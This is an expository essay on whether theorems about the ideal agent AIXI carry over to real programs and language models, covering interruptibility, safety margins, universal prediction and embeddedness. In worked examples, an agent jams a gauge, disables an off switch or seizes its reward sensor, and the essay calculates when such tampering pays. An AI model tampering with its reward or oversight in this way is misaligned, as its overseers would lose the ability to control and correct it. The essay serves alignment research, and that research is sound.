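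Safe interruptibility is a long-run property, so it implies nothing about any finite period. An agent could spend its first million cycles avoiding every place where people can interrupt it and still count as safely interruptible, if it could later learn what it had missed. An engineer who wants to know whether a cart will avoid its operators this year needs a bound on how many cycles the learning takes, and the theorem doesn't give one.

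That number depends partly on the operators. If they stop the cart on its t-th trip along the short route with probability 1 − 1/√t, it needs about 250,000 attempts to complete 1,000 uninterrupted trips. If the probability is 1 − 1/t², the expected number of uninterrupted trips stays below 1.65 however long the cart runs, and it may never learn the route's value.

Replacing the ideal agent with a program causes a further problem. Even without interruptions, no deterministic program can learn the best policy in every deterministic computable environment, because an environment that rewards only the actions the program does not choose is itself deterministic and computable.

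Q-learning avoids the problem because its theorem covers a much narrower class of environments, those with a limited number of states that the agent can visit repeatedly. Q-learning is itself a program and has the property directly, so nobody has to show that it approximates an ideal agent. Its guarantee still applies only in the long run and does not cover the first million cycles.

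## Using the ideal as a model of AI systems instead of a specification

Q-learning's safety theorem applies to an algorithm that people can run. No comparable theorem covers the most capable AI systems, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then adjust by reinforcement learning. Some researchers therefore use AIXI as a model of such systems. They hope that very capable systems will resemble AIXI closely enough for its theorems to inform arguments about safety. They don't plan to build AIXI or to prove that a program refines it.

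In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Cole Wyeth distinguishes using a theory as a model from implementing it, which means developing it until someone can turn it into code. Wyeth's examples of implementers include Kosoy, who wants to build an infra-Bayesian agent. A modeller wants explicit assumptions that fit a particular situation. AIXI is uncertain about its environment but has no limit on computation, which Wyeth considers roughly right for an agent much smarter than anything it deals with. Wyeth thinks agents with reflective oracles are a better model when several agents of similar intelligence reason about one another.

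### Four distances from the code

Kosoy replied that modelling and implementing are the ends of a spectrum, and described four points along it.

1. The theorems are about the exact algorithm in the AI system, so engineers could even verify them for the code.
2. The theorems are about an algorithm that is feasible in principle but impractical. The code is very close to it, and there are good arguments that the differences don't affect safety.
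3. The theorems are about an algorithm that inspired the code, but heuristics do much of the work. Q-learning stands in this relation to DQN, a version that uses a deep neural network.
4. The theorems are about something like AIXI, which is completely infeasible and barely resembles the code. There is still some reason to expect similar behaviour.

The proof about the seL4 kernel is at the first level, and MC-AIXI-CTW, as an approximation of AIXI, is at about the third. Kosoy adds that the evidence for a theorem and the justification for its assumptions can vary independently of how far the theorem is from the code. A flawless proof about AIXI may therefore be weak evidence about a particular program.

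For safety, Kosoy wants to be as close to the first level as possible. Models at the other end can still serve as a fallback, illustrate threats, and help researchers check whether a theory is developing in the right direction. One commenter replied that it is unrealistic to expect anything better than the third or fourth level.

Much depends on whether a system can contain a neural network and still have a theorem at the first or second level. Kosoy suggests three ways to do this. One is to conjecture that the network has the needed property, then test the conjecture. Another is to require the network to supply a formal certificate with each suggestion. For example, a network might propose valve settings with a proof that the pressure stays below a limit. A small, verified program would check the proof and reject the settings if it failed, so nobody would need to trust the network. However,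 the certificate covers only the limit written down, and it relies on a model of the pipes.

The third suggestion, the speculative one mentioned earlier, is to prove safety with a random or pseudorandom oracle in place of the network. A stronger version would cover every oracle in some broad complexity class.

### Predicting failure and predicting success

Wyeth is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict that a safety plan will fail. Wyeth thinks predicting success requires more of the model, which must stay accurate through vast increases in intelligence.

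Suppose a laboratory claims that any agent will keep a valve closed if it earns a reward whenever a gauge reads "closed". AIXI might jam the gauge and open the valve, and that one counterexample refutes the claim. If the laboratory claims only that its own agent will keep the valve closed, the counterexample applies only if that agent resembles AIXI in the relevant way, which takes a separate argument to show. The model is still useful, because the laboratory now has to explain what would stop its agent from jamming the gauge.

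A model can also predict failures that would never happen. Suppose the valve has an electronic lock that opens for anyone who enters the two prime factors of a certain 2,048-bit number. Once AIXI has learned how the lock works, it can enter the factors on its first attempt, because it is defined to take the best action without spending any time searching for it. A program has to factor the number first, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so the lock may stop the program even though it can't stop AIXI.

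### Whether claims of danger transfer better

Wyeth's main example of a useful conclusion is that AIXI probably seizes control of its reward mechanism by default. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study a closely related agent with a "delusion box" that lets it change its own inputs in any way.

Suppose an agent has a single chance to tamper with its reward sensor. Ordinary work yields a reward of 0.7 in every cycle. Tampering has a 0.95 probability of yielding 1 in every cycle, and otherwise yields nothing. The expected reward per cycle is therefore 0.70 for working and 0.95 for tampering, so AIXI tampers once it has learned these odds. Every deterministic epsilon-optimal program must also tamper if ε is 0.25 or less, because declining would lower its expected reward per cycle by 0.25.

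Whether this claim of danger transfers depends on the size of the margin, as it does for a claim of safety. Claims of danger may often have larger margins, since the ideal agent tampers because tampering brings a high reward. In the earlier example, leaving the off switch alone beat disabling it by only 0.005. But if good security cut the chance of successful tampering to 0.69, even AIXI would keep working instead of tampering.

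Nobody has shown that a trained network is epsilon-optimal for future reward, so the argument needs another premise to apply to trained networks. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth discusses Alex Turner's objection that rewards shape a network's behaviour without becoming its goal. For example, a network might pursue a proxy that happened to match reward throughout training, and keep pursuing it when it no longer matches. Wyeth replies that developers train networks for reward across a very wide range of tasks, and asks why a change of circumstances that could break a network's goal wouldn't also break its abilities.

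I don't find this reply convincing, because planning is useful for almost any goal. A network whose proxy stops matching reward could still plan as well as before. Wyeth says some confusion about the question remains.

If Turner is right, the system may not seize its reward channel as predicted, but designers still wouldn't know that it is safe, since it may cause harm in pursuit of something else. They may also lose the protection of a safety theorem that relies on the threat of a very low reward, as the one about golden handcuffs does.

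A commenter on Wyeth's essay objects that AIXI cannot capture this problem because its definition supplies the goal. The reply is that AIXI also has to learn how its rewards arise. If its prior gives too much weight to a misleading hypothesis, AIXI could stay wrong about its rewards, and it might then behave much like a network with the wrong goal.

### Carrying safety cases to language models

AIXI Labs, a small non-profit in London, has built a research programme on this use of AIXI. Its core team is Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. According to its 2026 announcement, AIXI Labs represents risks and safety measures as variants of AIXI, analyses them mathematically, and then aims to adapt the best measures to agents based on large language models and test them there. It also wants to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence would be dangerous.

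The founders don't plan to make language models more like AIXI, and say they would sooner argue against training them that way. They think it infeasible to base a theory of AI safety directly on efficient algorithms, because that would in practice require replacing deep learning. They also object that textbook reinforcement learning assumes there are no catastrophic traps, even though such traps are central to the problem.

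The programme relies on an analogy and experiments instead of a refinement proof. The original theorem was valuable because it covered every history, while experiments can only show that a safety measure works in the situations people test.

Wyeth expects statements about AIXI to hold for real systems only asymptotically, if at all, so the guarantees that might transfer are those "robust to constant factors". Wyeth thinks such factors would probably prevent anyone from giving a system exactly the right values, and so has more hope for control and for agents that accept correction.

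The golden-handcuffs theorem has a suitable form. If a program gives the hypotheses about disaster only an eighth of their proper weight, designers can compensate by making the penalty L eight times as large. They can't make this correction in a design that relies on an exact tie. But the constants in this theory can be enormous. If translating programs from one universal machine to another takes 100 extra bits, the weight of a hypothesis can change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A guarantee that still holds in principle may then require a penalty too large to use in practice.

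### Whether networks approximate universal prediction

The case for AIXI as a model of language models rests largely on how developers train them. A network predicts the next symbol and incurs a loss of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4 and half from one that lands heads with probability 1/4. After one head, the network minimizes its expected loss by giving the next head a probability of 3/4 · 3/4 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 5/8, which is also the prediction of a Bayesian mixture of the two coins.

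*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews the general result that the mixture of the sources in the training data is the unique predictor with the lowest expected loss. A network matches this predictor if it is flexible enough to represent the mixture and training finds the minimum. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of randomly chosen programs, with limits on program length and running time. Relaxing those limits would, in principle, bring the mixture closer to Solomonoff's mixture.

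Genewein and colleagues report that networks have matched exact Bayesian inference on some non-trivial sources. They also cite Falck and colleagues, who found that leading language models systematically violate a condition that Bayesian predictions must satisfy. This finding is consistent with the theorem, which covers only a perfectly trained network, but it shows that the networks in use don't meet the theorem's conditions.

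*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), by Wan and Mei, treats ordinary language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reply that low loss only means that a model fits its training data, which it can do without weighting programs by their length. They point out that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that the model's prior is already close to Solomonoff's. That assumption is most of what the argument needs to establish.

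Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on strings of digits generated by short programs. They compared each model with a simple code that predicts digits from how often each has appeared. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 assigns every string at least a tenth of the probability the code does, so it needs at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 more bits than the code to encode any string. After 24 digits, the best model needed 4.5 more bits than the code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

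The weight of 0.10 is a choice, and the code's weight in a universal mixture might be much lower. Over 256 digits, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, which would fit mixtures in which the code has a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. Other models kept falling further behind, which is harder to reconcile with any mixture that includes the code. The results are evidence against a general claim about language models, but they don't cover the largest ones. Zenil and colleagues regard systems such as Fable and Astra as better candidates because, in their view, these are no longer purely statistical models.

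Even a network very close to the mixture might predict badly in some environments. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, suppose that a predictor's total expected loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. Its total squared error then exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69η, but only on average over environments, weighted by their prior. For η = 0.01, this average excess is less than 0.007 over all time.

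In a single environment μ, the extra error can be as large as about η/w(μ), where w(μ) is the environment's weight. Li and Teng show this by taking an opening string that is very unlikely under the mixture but certain in μ, then replacing a long run of good predictions after it with 50/50 predictions. If the string has probability 2⁻³⁰ and η is 0.01, they can replace about 10.7 million predictions, because errors after such an unlikely string add little to the average. Those predictions add about 5.4 million to the total squared error in μ. If μ has a weight of about 2⁻³⁰, the exact mixture's total error there is at most about 21.

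The theory and the experiments therefore support the claim that a program can be close to the ideal on average, over histories that the training data make likely. They don't support a bound on the error after every history, which no program can achieve for the Solomonoff prior. This matters for safety because the program could be far from the ideal after the unusual readings that precede an accident.

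Designers can guard against errors in a rare kind of situation by training on it more often. If they devote 1 per cent of the training data to emergencies and still achieve η = 0.01, Li and Teng's theorem limits the average extra error in those emergencies to about 8.9 in total, however rare they are in ordinary use. The extra error is measured against a predictor designed for exactly that mix of emergencies. This works only for emergencies that somebody thought to include, whereas the golden-handcuffs theorem also covers simple events that nobody listed.

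All this evidence is about prediction, but AIXI also chooses actions. *From AGI to ASI* describes explicit planning as an addition to the predictor. It leaves open how far today's agent software, or training by reinforcement learning, supplies the planning that AIXI's definition requires.

### Whether practical training leads to AIXI

AIXI Labs believes that agents which learn continually and pursue long-term rewards converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. Its founders say that this claim needs to be more rigorous and that they are unsure how close the convergence is or what path it takes.

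A commenter on the announcement finds it plausible that researchers can define a series of agents that converges to AIXI, but sees little reason to think that the systems companies actually train will follow such a series. Reward is AIXI's whole objective, whereas developers use it as a signal to produce some desired behaviour, and a training method that stops producing that behaviour is no longer useful to them. Companies have settled on learning from text followed by reinforcement learning on separate tasks, partly because people can judge a single task fairly easily. The commenter expects that any method that replaces this one will have to solve the same problem of communicating what people want.

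Wyeth's essay offers a partial answer. Companies want agents to work on longer tasks and to keep learning while they work, so agents may soon receive rewards many times during a single deployment. That would bring their situation closer to AIXI's, but it wouldn't show that they choose actions as AIXI does, and commercial pressure towards useful behaviour could still make them act less like it. Whether their behaviour converges to AIXI's is an empirical question that a theorem about the limit can't settle.

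### A program is part of its environment

AIXI's definition separates the agent from its environment, and only percepts and actions pass between them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't live inside the game. A running program has no such separation, because its computer is part of the world it acts on.

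Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied the theory of safe agents, devised a game in which AIXItl fails for this reason. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if Rob commits in advance to dropping his cargo. Omega can't simulate Rob's whole program, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory and trades only if they contain a simple program that is certain to drop the cargo.

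If Rob runs AIXItl, he never gets the $100. AIXItl controls only the register that holds its next action, so it can't put the required program in the other registers. More computing time or practice rounds wouldn't help, and even AIXI would fail, although a short program written for the game wins.

In another of Soares's games, Rob can exploit Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats his computer. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Omega notices the heat, it refuses to cooperate and each gets 1. AIXItl runs its huge search before every action, so it gets 1, while a program that cooperated without calculating would get 2.

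These failures would occur even if the program refined its specification exactly. A policy gives an action for each history but leaves out memory contents and heat, just as Lamport's specification of an hour clock leaves out the minutes. This is harmless only if nothing in the environment responds to the omitted details. Omega does respond to them, so two programs with identical policies can earn different rewards, and we can no longer infer what either program earns from a theorem about the policy's value.

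One reply to Soares is to run AIXItl on a virtual machine. Each action would be a complete program for Rob that would run and then restore AIXItl from a backup. AIXItl could then pass Omega's check. But it still wouldn't understand that it could be destroyed, and something in the environment might damage the backup.

Designers could instead connect AIXItl's output directly to its own code. But after the first step, a different program might be running, and the theorems about AIXItl would not cover it. Another critic of the example expects such an agent to overwrite itself with something useless before it learns how its code works. The critic adds that the winning program had an unfair advantage because its designer already knew the rules.

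Wyeth and Hutter examine a more direct repair, called joint AIXI, which uses the Solomonoff prior to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. They test it in an environment where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. These sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. If its predictions are rescaled by Solomonoff normalisation, it learns every deterministic environment whose percepts never stop, whatever the actions.

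Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of agents that have reflective oracles and can include themselves among their hypotheses. These agents still have unlimited computation, so it is unclear how they would treat improvements to their own hardware or code.

Wyeth argues that the objection matters less for AI as it is now developing, because self-improvement looks more like faster software engineering than like an agent rewriting its own mind. That may answer the worry about self-rewriting, but ordinary damage remains a problem. Soares points out that AIXItl wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code, because in its model it goes on acting as AIXItl whatever happens to the computer. Applying a theorem about AIXI to a running system therefore requires separate evidence that neither the environment nor the agent's own actions will change the program.
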